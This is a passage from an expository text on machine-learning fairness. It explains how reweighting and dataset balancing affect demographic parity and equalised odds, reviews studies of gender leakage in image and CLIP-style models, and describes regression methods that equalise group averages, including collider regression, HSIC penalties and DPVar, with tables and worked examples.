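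When the event was equally common in both groups, reweighting changed almost nothing. When it was more common in one group, reweighting led to fewer positive predictions and more missed cases in that group. The table gives the results for logistic regression. The missed-case rate is the share of people with the event whom the model fails to flag.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Change in positive predictions | Change in missed-case rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
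|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the population (13.5% against 10%) | −1.5 points | +6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of the population (13.5% against 10%) | −0.9 points | +3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of the population (10% against 7%) | −1.0 points | +5.3 points | 53 |
| Four-fifths of the population (10% against 7%) | −0.4 points | +2.0 points | 20 |

In the worst case, the missed-case rate of the smaller group rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. The gap between the groups' rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would see an improvement with no drawback.

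Reweighting raised the missed-case rate of the higher-prevalence group with all six classifiers. For a small group, the rise ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the two groups' missed-case rates were almost equal before reweighting and 4.3 points apart after it.

Reweighting shifts a small group's predictions more because it moves each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is closer to the larger group's prevalence. For logistic regression, Ionescu and colleagues give the shift as the log-odds of the overall prevalence minus the log-odds of the group's own prevalence, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For the higher-prevalence group, the shift was −0.26 when the group was a fifth of the population and −0.07 when it was four-fifths.

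A parity gap remained in every case where prevalence differed. When the event was more common in group A, the gap in positive predictions fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points. When it was less common in group A, the gap fell from 3.8 to 1.7 points.

About half was left because reweighting removes only the difference in overall prevalence between the groups. In the first case, being in group A adds 0.7 to a person's log-odds for given features. But the overall prevalences, 13.5 and 10 per cent, differ by only 0.34 in log-odds, because people's other features vary so much within each group. Reweighting removes the 0.34 and leaves 0.36, so a person in group A still gets a higher prediction than someone in group B with the same features.

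In these simulations the other features were independent of the group, so a blind model would have satisfied demographic parity without any weights. But it would have done so by not accounting for a real difference in risk, and would have tended to miss more cases in the higher-risk group.

### Aiming at equalised odds

Some developers reweight data to achieve equalised odds instead of demographic parity. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated but imperfect predictions can satisfy equalised odds only if the groups have the same base rate, and reweighting equalises these rates in the training data.

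Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, derive this necessary condition for logistic regression and note that it does not guarantee equalised odds. They propose different weights, which make positive labels exactly half of every group. In every group, the average prediction for people with label 0 and the average for people with label 1 then add up to 1, so if one group's average for label 1 is lower than another's, its average for label 0 must be higher. On census data with four groups defined by sex and race, the largest gap in true positive rates was 0.19 without weights, 0.17 with Kamiran and Calders' weights and 0.08 with FairBalance's. Accuracy was 85, 84 and 81 per cent respectively.

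*FairReweighing* extends the original method to regression. Because real-valued labels may never repeat, it replaces the probabilities with estimated densities:

w(a, y) = ρ(a) ρ(y) / ρ(a, y)

One version estimates a density by counting the records within a fixed distance of a point. The other places a small bell curve on each record and adds up the curves. Both also work for continuous attributes, such as the percentage of a town's residents who are black. In the paper's tests with yes-or-no labels and attributes, both versions gave the same results as the original method.

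The paper proves that the weights give equalised odds on the training data if X ⊥ A | Y, the same condition as before. The weighted distribution is then P(a) P(x, y), so the attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the features give, and an aware model learns not to use it. But under this condition, any blind model satisfies equalised odds without weights, because its predictions depend only on X. The optimal blind regressor trained without weights is the same function as the optimal aware one trained with them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer reweighting to leaving the attribute out.

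The experiments used linear regression on three datasets: simulated jump heights for 5,000 people, first-year grades of 22,407 law students and crime rates in 1,994 American communities. The results are averages over 20 repetitions, with each model trained on half of the data and tested on the other half. The measure of equalised odds violations was the estimated mutual information between prediction and attribute given the label. The ranges below cover the two versions of the method.

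| Label | Attribute | Violation before | Violation after | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump height | Gender | 0.157 | 0.016–0.017 | 0.019 | 0.019–0.020 |
| Law school grades | Race | 0.056 | 0.014–0.017 | 0.073 | 0.074–0.079 |
| Crime rate | Race | 0.191 | 0.022–0.023 | 0.020 | 0.023–0.024 |

The violations fell by 70 to 90 per cent but did not disappear, and the error for crime rates rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The method had fewer violations than three earlier ones, though the paper acknowledges that those were not designed for equalised odds. The paper does not compare the method with an unweighted model that leaves out the attribute, so it does not show whether the weights achieve more than leaving out the attribute would.

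### Different base rates or biased records?

One objection to reweighting is that groups may differ for legitimate reasons. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a model trained as if it were equally common would miss many women who have it. The usual reply is that the recorded labels may be wrong. One of Kamiran and Calders' motivating examples is an employment bureau that records a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, although companies had systematically favoured white men for senior posts.

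Blum and Stangl (2019) model such a case in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Two groups have equal true base rates, but a biased labeller marks some able members of one group as unable. Suppose the best possible classifier accepts half of each group and is correct for 90 per cent of the people it accepts and 90 per cent of those it rejects. If the labeller marks half of the able people in the disadvantaged group as unable, only 45 per cent of the people in that group whom the classifier should accept have a positive label, so a classifier trained for accuracy on these labels rejects them all.

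Blum and Stangl consider giving more weight to the group's positive records until its weighted share of positive labels matches the other group's. In this example, each positive record must count three times as much as a negative one. The weighted share of positive labels among those who should be accepted then rises to 71 per cent, so the trained model accepts them again. The correction is incomplete because their true chance of being able is 90 per cent.

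*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in several datasets, and found that this hurt fairness considerably more than having too few records from the group. But Blum and Stangl's correction for biased labels assumes that the groups' true base rates are equal, which people often dispute.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to illustrate the difficulty. If the condition is more common in a minority group and doctors record it accurately, reweighting will cause the model to miss more of that group's cases. If doctors screen the group less often, the records may show too few cases, and reweighting may partly correct the error. Researchers disagree about whether the true rates differ. The recorded labels alone cannot show whether they do, but screening a sample from every group in the same way could.

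The law sometimes requires equal treatment of groups even when they really do differ. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

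## Photo collections balanced by gender, and when balancing works

Reweighting changes how often each combination of label and attribute occurs, but not the features within each combination. This is a bigger problem with photographs than with job applications, because a photograph contains far more than anyone labels. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing a photo collection by gender would make it impossible to guess people's gender from an image-recognition model's outputs.

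The experiments used two collections of photographs of people. COCO labels the objects in each picture, and imSitu labels each picture with one activity, such as cooking. The models had to recognise the objects or the activity, and gender was not one of their outputs.

### Leakage

Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier, the attacker, to predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when given only the correct labels, and model leakage is its accuracy when given only the model's outputs. The attacker's pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so random guesses would be right half the time.

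If a model made mistakes at random, its outputs would reveal less about gender than the correct labels do, because the mistakes would weaken any link between the outputs and gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured leakage again. They say that a model amplifies bias if its leakage is higher than this adjusted figure.

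They balanced the collections by discarding pictures until each object or activity appeared about as often with men as with women. Accuracy in the last row is the F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false ones.

| | COCO, all | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
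| Dataset leakage, adjusted for accuracy | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Model's accuracy (F1) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing imSitu cut the accuracy of guessing gender from its labels to 54.0 per cent, which is close to chance, from 68.3 per cent. The accuracy of guessing gender from the model's outputs, called model leakage, fell only from 76.9 to 74.8 per cent. In COCO, model leakage fell further, from 70.5 to 63.2 per cent, but amplification stayed about the same in both collections.

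The amplification figures compare leakage from yes-or-no labels with leakage from the model's raw scores, which are real numbers for every possible object or activity. These scores can contain information about gender even when the model's final answer does not. This difference does not explain why model leakage fell so little in imSitu, because the attacker saw raw scores both before and after balancing.

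Balancing also removed 73 per cent of the COCO pictures and 40 per cent of the imSitu ones, and the models became less accurate. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data.

### Cues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things that are correlated with gender. Suppose a collection shows as many men as women cooking. If children often appear in the cooking pictures, a model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing the collection for children as well would require labelling them first.

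Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found such cues everywhere. They trained classifiers to predict gender from altered pictures and measured how often a classifier rated a random picture of a woman as more likely to show a woman than a random picture of a man. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On COCO, the score was still 71 per cent when a rectangle completely covered each person. It was 58 per cent when the classifier had only the average amounts of red, green and blue in the picture, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were in close-up.

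Wang and colleagues tried to remove the cues by training the model against a critic, a classifier that predicts gender from the model's internal representation of the picture. The model learns to do its task while making the critic's predictions less accurate. On the full imSitu collection, this reduced model leakage from 76.9 to 62.7 per cent, far more than balancing did, while the F1 score fell only from 40.1 to 37.9. Combining it with balancing reduced leakage to 57.5 per cent, but the F1 score fell to 30.4.

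Another version of the method blanks out parts of the picture itself. When Meister and colleagues applied it to COCO, 77 per cent of the pixels it removed were in the background, which may contain objects the model has to recognise. They conclude that removing gender cues from photographs is largely infeasible, and recommend methods that take gender into account openly. They did not test the version that works on internal representations, which had given Wang and colleagues their best results. They also caution that a cue's presence in a dataset does not prove that a model will use it or that anyone will be harmed.

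### A condition under which balancing works

Balancing does work for some kinds of data. To identify which, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, split the features into parts by what each part is causally connected to. Suppose a model names the animal in a photo, and the attribute is the type of landscape. The animal's shape is connected only to the label, while the snow or grass around it is connected only to the attribute. The colour of its fur may be connected to both, because it depends on the species and on where the animal lives.

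Write L for the part connected only to the label, and R for everything else in the picture. Balancing works if two things are true of the original data:

- L ⊥ A | Y: among pictures with the same label, L has the same distribution for every value of the attribute.
- R ⊥ (Y, L) | A: among pictures with the same attribute, R gives no information about the label or about L.

The distribution of the features given label and attribute is then P(l | y) P(r | a), and after balancing the joint distribution is

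P_w(l, r, y, a) = P(l | y) P(y) × P(r | a) P(a)

The label and L are now independent of the attribute and R. The best prediction therefore uses L alone and ignores the landscape, even though it is still in the picture. The prediction and label are jointly independent of the attribute, so demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency all hold in the balanced data. If the label depends on the attribute again when people use the model, equalised odds still holds, because L ⊥ A | Y.

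Balancing helps here in a way that hiding the attribute does not, because a blind model trained on unbalanced data could still recognise the landscape from R and use it to guess the animal. Schrouff and colleagues also prove that the balanced model's error stays the same however strongly animal and landscape are correlated, as long as the share of each label does not change. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work in some cases that violate it.

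### Handwritten digits with coloured noise

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The label was 1 for digits of 5 or more and 0 for the rest, with 2 per cent of labels wrong. They replaced the top of each picture with red or blue noise, whose colour represented the attribute. In the original data, 95 per cent of pictures labelled 0 had red noise, compared with 10 per cent of those labelled 1.

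In the pictures used to test every model, colour was independent of the label. The equalised-odds gap below is the difference between the groups' average predictions among pictures with the same label, averaged over the two labels. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and attribute.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
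| Not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Balanced, with a second cue | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
| Balanced, with colour set by label and attribute together | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |

The condition holds in the simple case because the digit's shape depends only on the label and the colour only on the attribute. Balancing almost eliminated the gap. A classifier predicting the colour from the model's internal representation was 99.6 per cent accurate without balancing, but no better than chance with balancing.

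The second cue was a green cross at the top left or top right of the picture. Its position remained correlated with the label after label and colour were balanced, and the model learned to rely on it, much as a model trained on photos balanced by gender might rely on children to recognise cooking.

### A colour that mixes label and attribute

In the last row of the table, the noise was blue if the label Y, the attribute A, or both were 1, and red otherwise, so colour = OR(Y, A). A simplified version in which colour is the only feature can be solved by hand. In this version, Y and A are independent fair coin flips, so their four combinations are equally likely.

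| Label Y | Attribute A | Colour | Prediction, A hidden | Prediction, A visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | red | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | blue | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | blue | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | blue | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With A hidden, red means that the label is always 0. Blue occurs in three combinations, and the label is 1 in two of them, so the best prediction is 2/3. Half of group 0 is red and half is blue, so its average prediction is 1/3. Everyone in group 1 is blue, so its average prediction is 2/3, twice as high, although the label averages 1/2 in both groups. Y and A are already independent, so every weight is 1 and balancing cannot help.

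With A visible, the average prediction is 1/2 in both groups, by the tower property. But members of group 0 receive a prediction of 0 or 1, because the colour reveals their label, while everyone in group 1 receives 1/2. Revealing A reduces the mean squared error from 0.167 to 0.125 but increases the equalised-odds gap from 1/3 to 1/2. People with label 1 receive the same prediction in both groups when A is hidden, but when it is visible they receive 1 in group 0 and 1/2 in group 1.

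The averages can differ even when the colour does not follow the rule exactly. Schrouff and colleagues let the feature be 1 with probability p if Y or A is 1, and with probability q otherwise. The blind averages differ whenever p and q differ. For example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, they are about 0.40 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1.

The gap of 0.554 in the digit experiment arose partly because Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on pictures coloured by the OR rule but tested it on pictures coloured by the attribute alone. All red pictures had label 0 in training, but half had label 1 in testing, and the model got practically all of these wrong, which accounts for the worst-group accuracy of zero. On data like its training data, the gap could not have been more than 0.5, because all pictures with label 1 were blue there and the two groups would have received the same predictions for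 these pictures. The experiment shows that balancing did not stop the model from using colour, but it exaggerates how unequal the predictions would be if the colours still followed the OR rule.

### Choosing features that leave the label independent

In the OR example, Y is independent of A, but not among people with the same colour. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, study this problem for factors such as the background of a photo. They use an example with two features:

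X₁ = Y − A + noise and X₂ = Y + A + noise

In one example, Y and A are independent and all variables are normally distributed with mean zero. Y has variance 1, A has variance 0.5, and the noise has variance 1.5 in X₁ and 0.5 in X₂. Knowing A as well as X₁ improves the prediction of Y, because adding A to X₁ leaves only Y and noise. Y therefore depends on A given the features. The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ is 0.26X₁ + 0.43X₂, and A does not cancel out of this sum.

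Adding the two features together cancels it. Puli and colleagues call such a summary an uncorrelating representation, because the label remains independent of A among people with the same summary.

| Inputs | Best prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.70Y + 0.17A + noise | 0.304 |
| The sum X₁ + X₂ only | 0.67Y + noise | 0.333 |
| X₁, X₂ and A | 0.73Y + noise | 0.273 |

Using only the sum makes the predictions independent of A, but increases the error by about a tenth. If A is available when the model is in use, it is better to include it as an input, because the model can then subtract it from the features exactly. Chiappa and Isaac's fixed penalty on women's test scores could be subtracted in the same way. Subtraction doesn't help with the OR rule, because everyone in group 1 has the same colour whatever their label.

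For more complicated data, Puli and colleagues first balance the label against the attribute. They then train a representation to be as informative as possible about the label, with a penalty if the representation and label are not jointly independent of the attribute. If training fully achieves this joint independence, predictions from the representation meet all three main fairness criteria in the balanced data.

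Puli and colleagues tested the method on photos of water birds and land birds. In training, 90 per cent of the birds appeared against their usual background, and in testing 90 per cent appeared against the other one. The method classified 83 per cent of the test photos correctly, compared with 66 per cent for ordinary training. A model trained on photos whose backgrounds were unrelated to the type of bird reached 90 per cent. They did not test balancing without the penalty, so the experiment does not show how much the penalty adds.

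### Blond hair and a fairness penalty

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which features combine information about the label and the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues tried balancing on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label, and tested all the models on balanced data. In the original data, about half of the women and 7 per cent of the men are blond.

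| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after training on other pictures | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data, with a fairness penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing halved the gap, and first training the model on a large general picture collection made little further difference. The fairness penalty, which discourages different predictions for men and women with the same hair colour, nearly removed the gap, but the model then did very badly on the worst group. Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that some other characteristic is correlated with both hair colour and gender, as the green cross was with the digits and their colours. Their evidence is indirect because they did not identify the characteristic.

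Balancing can make a penalty harmful when the two are combined. Schrouff and colleagues show this with Amazon reviews, where the label is whether readers found a review helpful. They added an artificial attribute that was correlated with helpfulness, and marked it in the text by changing the spelling of common words. Here the text influences the label, unlike in the digits example, where the label causes the features.

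To see what goes wrong, suppose there are two equally large groups of reviews, each half detailed and half short, and readers find them helpful at the following rates.

| Group | Detailed reviews found helpful | Short reviews found helpful | Detailed share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 45% |

Before balancing, detail is independent of the group, so a model can use it without making its predictions depend on the group. Helpful reviews are rarer in group 0, so balancing gives them more weight there. Because most helpful reviews are detailed, detail becomes more common in group 0 than in the other group. A penalty for predictions that depend on the group now discourages the model from using detail, even though detail makes a review more helpful in both groups.

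On the original data, a strong enough penalty of this kind kept accuracy almost constant when Schrouff and colleagues varied the correlation between attribute and label in the test data. On balanced data, penalties of medium strength made accuracy depend more on that correlation, and models were less accurate overall. Balancing without a penalty still gave an equalised-odds gap of 0.060, compared with 0.542 with neither balancing nor a penalty.

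The two methods can work together. When the label and attribute together set the colour of the digits, adding a penalty to training on balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy. With the green cross, adding the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise developers to work out the causal diagram before deciding whether to balance.

### Models trained on captioned pictures

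Many newer models are trained on captioned pictures from the web, with no fixed list of labels to balance. CLIP, an influential type, scores how well a text fits a picture. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models to test the effects of balancing. They selected training examples so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with a list of occupations.

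The study measured two kinds of bias. A model has representation bias if it matches pictures unrelated to gender with "man" more readily than with "woman", or the reverse. It has association bias if it links an occupation more strongly with one gender. Balancing reduced both. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data a model was trained on, so balancing only the data in the final 10 per cent of training reduced it substantially. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came early or late.

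Alabdulmohsin and colleagues were also concerned about unlabelled cues. Even if the data show men and women as pilots equally often, a cockpit resembles other machines, which may appear more often with men in other pictures. So they also tried removing gender's correlation with such proxies, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but left association bias worse than balancing on occupations alone did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

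They also tested a newer design, SigLIP, by giving it a random photo of a man and one of a woman and having it choose which person had a given occupation. Without balancing, the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman differed by up to 38.8 percentage points, depending on the occupation. With balancing that included the proxies, the largest difference was 29.9 points. On two other sets of photos, the largest difference fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5. Accuracy on standard tests rose slightly, but most of the association remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine balancing with other methods.

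*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a later family of models trained with the same balancing techniques. One of the original SigLIP models matched random pictures to men rather than women 85.5 per cent of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. The new model of the same size was 7.3 points above. The new models also differ in their training data and methods, so balancing may not account for all of the improvement. The paper's fairness results do not include the association between gender and occupation, which had been harder to remove.

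*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's bias comes from simple co-occurrence in its training data. Software labelled the apparent gender of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. How often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP models and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This suggests that balancing these co-occurrences could remove much of the bias. The rest may come from indirect cues like the cockpit, or from relationships that the study's straight-line fit could not capture.

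The amount of bias an auditor finds in a model that answers questions about pictures depends on the question. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four such models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, the four models called hairdressers male 88 to 97 per cent of the time, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers are women. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the models' internal representations leaned female even though their answers were mostly male. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

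Balancing the training set does not fully determine how a model treats gender, because users can also give it examples along with a question. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested the effect of such examples on six models. Examples showing one gender shifted the models' captions and choice of pronouns towards that gender, mainly by reducing accuracy for the other. Automatically choosing examples similar to the new picture did not help, because the chosen examples reproduced the gender imbalance of the collection they came from. Replacing the example photos with computer-generated ones, while keeping their captions, reduced the bias without making the models' captions worse.

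## Building equal averages into the regressor

Instead of balancing the training data, a developer can change the regressor itself. The developer must choose whether to require the same average prediction in every group or the same distribution of predictions. The developer must also choose how to impose that requirement, which can be done by correcting the predictions after training, adding a penalty to the training loss, or restricting the hypothesis class, the set of functions from which training selects the regressor. Each method can target equal averages or equal distributions. The two choices are easy to confuse, and some penalties that researchers introduced to make predictions independent of an attribute equalise only averages in practice.

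When the label is independent of the attribute, requiring equal averages does not make the optimal attribute-aware regressor less accurate, because its averages are already equal. A regressor trained on limited data usually has slightly unequal averages, and equalizing them makes it more accurate. Bouabid and colleagues developed a method called collider regression to exploit this, with the aim of improving accuracy rather than fairness.

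### Subtracting the average

The method assumes the diagram Y → X ← A, and that the developer has centred the label by subtracting its overall average, so that E[Y] = 0. The optimal regressor then satisfies E[f* | A] = 0. Collider regression imposes the same condition on a trained regressor in three steps:

1. Train f in the usual way to predict Y from X and A.
2. Train a second regressor to predict the output of f from A alone. This estimates h(A) = E[f | A].
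3. Use g = f − h(A) as the prediction, and add the label's overall average back if necessary.

The proof that this helps takes a few lines. Since Y − f = (Y − g) − h(A),

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − g)²] − 2E[(Y − g)h(A)] + E[h(A)²]

At every value of A, both Y and g average 0, so the middle term is 0 and the mean squared error falls by exactly E[h(A)²], the mean square of what the developer subtracts. Mathematicians call this kind of subtraction an orthogonal projection. The argument requires only that the label is mean independent of A, and the causal diagram matters only as a reason to believe that it is.

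In the faulty-test example, the test works only for applicants of above-average age. Suppose that training on limited data produces f* + 0.3A instead of the optimal f*, so that predictions wrongly rise with age. Since f* averages 0 at every age, h(A) = 0.3A, and subtracting it reduces the mean squared error by 0.3² × E[A²] = 0.09.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.59 | 0.50 |
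| Average prediction, measured group | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average prediction, unmeasured group | −0.24 | 0 |
| Variance of predictions, measured group | 1.03 | 1 |
| Variance of predictions, unmeasured group | 0.03 | 0 |

The averages are now equal, but the spreads differ as much as before. The correction also removes only errors that affect the averages. If the regressor instead exaggerated every prediction by a fifth, the mean squared error would be 0.52 and the correction would not change it, because the average prediction at every age would already be 0.

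The developer has to estimate h(A). If the second regressor returns 0.2A instead of 0.3A, the error is 0.51, which is still an improvement. If it returns 0.7A, the error is 0.66, which is worse than making no correction. More data helps, and because the second step needs no labels, a company could include applicants it never hired, whose ability it never observed.

The correction uses A at prediction time, because an applicant's age determines how much to subtract. If the attribute is gender or race, the correction adjusts scores by group, which American law forbids for employment tests.

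The correction also assumes that the label is mean independent of the attribute. If it is not, forcing equal averages on the optimal attribute-aware regressor raises its mean squared error by Var(E[Y | A]). For example, if ability averages 54 in one group and 46 in another of equal size, the error rises by 16. Bouabid and colleagues warn that a wrong causal diagram would probably make predictions worse.

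### Searching only among functions that obey the constraint

The developer can also restrict the hypothesis class, before training, to functions that satisfy the constraint. For linear functions of a single feature X, for example, the restricted class would be the functions w(X − E[X | A]), which average 0 at every value of A for any number w.

Bouabid and colleagues do this for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit curves. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two cases are, and the prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cases:

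f(x) = Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Training chooses the weights in the sum of similarities to fit the labels, with a penalty on functions that are too irregular. Here x includes the attribute. Subtracting E[f | A] from such a sum f is the same as subtracting from each similarity its average among people with the same attribute value. Bouabid and colleagues subtract this average for both of the cases being compared, which gives a new kernel. Every weighted sum of the new similarities averages 0 at every value of A, so ordinary training with the new kernel searches only among functions that obey the constraint. The functions obey it only approximately, because the averages are again estimated from data.

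Bouabid and colleagues prove that applying the correction after ordinary kernel regression gives a strictly positive expected gain under mild conditions. Their lower bound on the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled cases. This makes sense because a regressor trained on plenty of data nearly satisfies the constraint without the correction.

They tested both approaches on simulated data with 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, where X and A each had three numbers. Over 100 repetitions, the constraint reduced the error of both kernel regression and random forests. The reduction was largest with few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. It was also larger for kernel regression when A had more numbers, but not for random forests.

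The second test used the climate example. The task was to infer the effect of airborne particles from the global temperature and the effect of carbon dioxide, which serves as A. The data came from a simplified climate model with added noise. There were 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled cases, and the results are averages over 100 datasets.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true effect |
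|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Random forest, corrected | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Kernel regression | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Kernel regression, corrected | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Kernel regression, restricted class | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The error fell by 1 to 2 per cent. That is less than the variation between datasets (a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04), although the improvement was statistically significant in tests that compared the methods on the same datasets. Restricting the class did no better than correcting the predictions afterwards, which is simpler and works with any regressor.

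### Penalising dependence

A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. Training minimises

E[(Y − f)²] + α × D(f, A)

where D measures how strongly predictions depend on the attribute and the developer chooses the weight α. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, used a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It combines the squared covariances between functions of the prediction and functions of the attribute, and the kernels determine which functions it takes into account. A linear kernel allows only straight-line functions. A Gaussian kernel allows a class rich enough to approximate practically any function.

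| Kernel on predictions | Kernel on the attribute | HSIC is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Predictions and attribute are uncorrelated |
| Linear | Gaussian | The average prediction is the same at every value of the attribute |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Predictions are independent of the attribute |

Pérez-Suay and colleagues call a model "totally fair" if its predictions are independent of the attribute, but both their regression methods use a linear kernel on predictions. With the faulty test for older and younger applicants, either penalty would be zero. In *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues deliberately make the same choice and state that it targets only averages. With this kernel and squared error, the best regressor has an explicit formula, even when the penalty covers several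 attributes at once, such as gender and race.

The formula is easiest to read for a single centred feature and linear kernels, where the best coefficient is

β = Cov(X, Y) / (Var(X) + α Cov(X, A)²)

The more strongly the feature varies with the attribute, the more the penalty shrinks its coefficient. A feature uncorrelated with the attribute keeps its full coefficient.

Li and colleagues use a simulation to show why penalising predictions can be better than cleaning the features. The true value to be predicted had a random size, which was visible in one feature. Its sign was positive if A and another quantity D had the same sign, and negative otherwise. D was independent of A, so the true value was too, but predicting its sign required both A and D. The recorded labels also contained noise and a bias in favour of cases with positive A. The table gives results for Gaussian process regression,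 a relative of kernel regression whose settings can be fitted to the data.

| Method | Correlation of predictions with A | Variance explained, recorded labels | Variance explained, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.39 | 61% | 36% |
| Strong penalty | 0.01 | 40% | 53% |
| A left out | 0.32 | 20% | 10% |
| Features made independent of A | −0.01 | −1% | −1% |

The penalty made predictions match the biased labels less closely but the true values more closely. A developer who saw only the recorded labels would have counted this as a loss of accuracy. Making the features independent of A removed A and left only D, so the model could no longer predict the sign. The negative percentages mean the model did slightly worse than always guessing the average.

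The penalty does not always help. In ordinary kernel regression on the same data, a moderately strong penalty raised the variance explained in the true values from 33 to 47 per cent, but a stronger one lowered it to 32 per cent. On real data about violent crime in American communities, with race as the attribute, the penalty cut Li and colleagues' measure of dependence from 0.050 to 0.0024, but the root mean squared error rose from 0.63 to 0.77, which means the mean squared error grew by about half. Nobody knows how much of that rise reflects bias in the crime records and how much is a real loss of accuracy.

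Pérez-Suay and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they predicted whether married Indonesian women used contraception. Reducing dependence on characteristics such as education raised the classification error by 2 to 5 per cent. They also found that a penalised kernel model usually did better with the attribute as an input than without it. In one simulation, a model that was given the attribute and penalised for dependence had about 30 per cent less error than a model without the attribute at the same level of dependence.

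### DPVar

If only averages matter, a developer can penalise differences in averages directly. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* does this with DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute:

DPVar(f) = Var(E[f | A])

Training minimises E[(Y − f)²] + α DPVar(f). With a sufficiently flexible attribute-aware regressor, each group's average prediction at the minimum keeps 1/(1 + α) of its original distance from the overall average. If ability averages 54 and 46 in two equally large groups, α = 1 moves the average predictions to 52 and 48. This halves the gap and adds 4 to the mean squared error, whereas closing the gap completely would add 16. A penalty can therefore remove much of a gap with a modest loss of accuracy. If the label is independent of the attribute, the group averages are already equal, and the penalty does not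 change the optimal regressor.

However, the paper's regressors are attribute-blind, and for them the penalty can substantially reduce accuracy even when the label is independent of the attribute. In the music example with gender hidden, halving the gap in average predictions requires α = 400 and raises the mean squared error from 0.086 to 0.127. Closing the gap completely requires ignoring the initial test and predicting 0.5 for everyone, which raises the error to 0.25. Making gender an input closes the gap without any loss of accuracy.

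For an attribute with a few values, estimating E[f | A] means averaging the predictions in each group. For continuous attributes, such as the percentages of a town's residents of different ages and races, hardly any two cases share a value. The average also changes whenever the regressor does. The paper therefore trains two neural networks on two levels:

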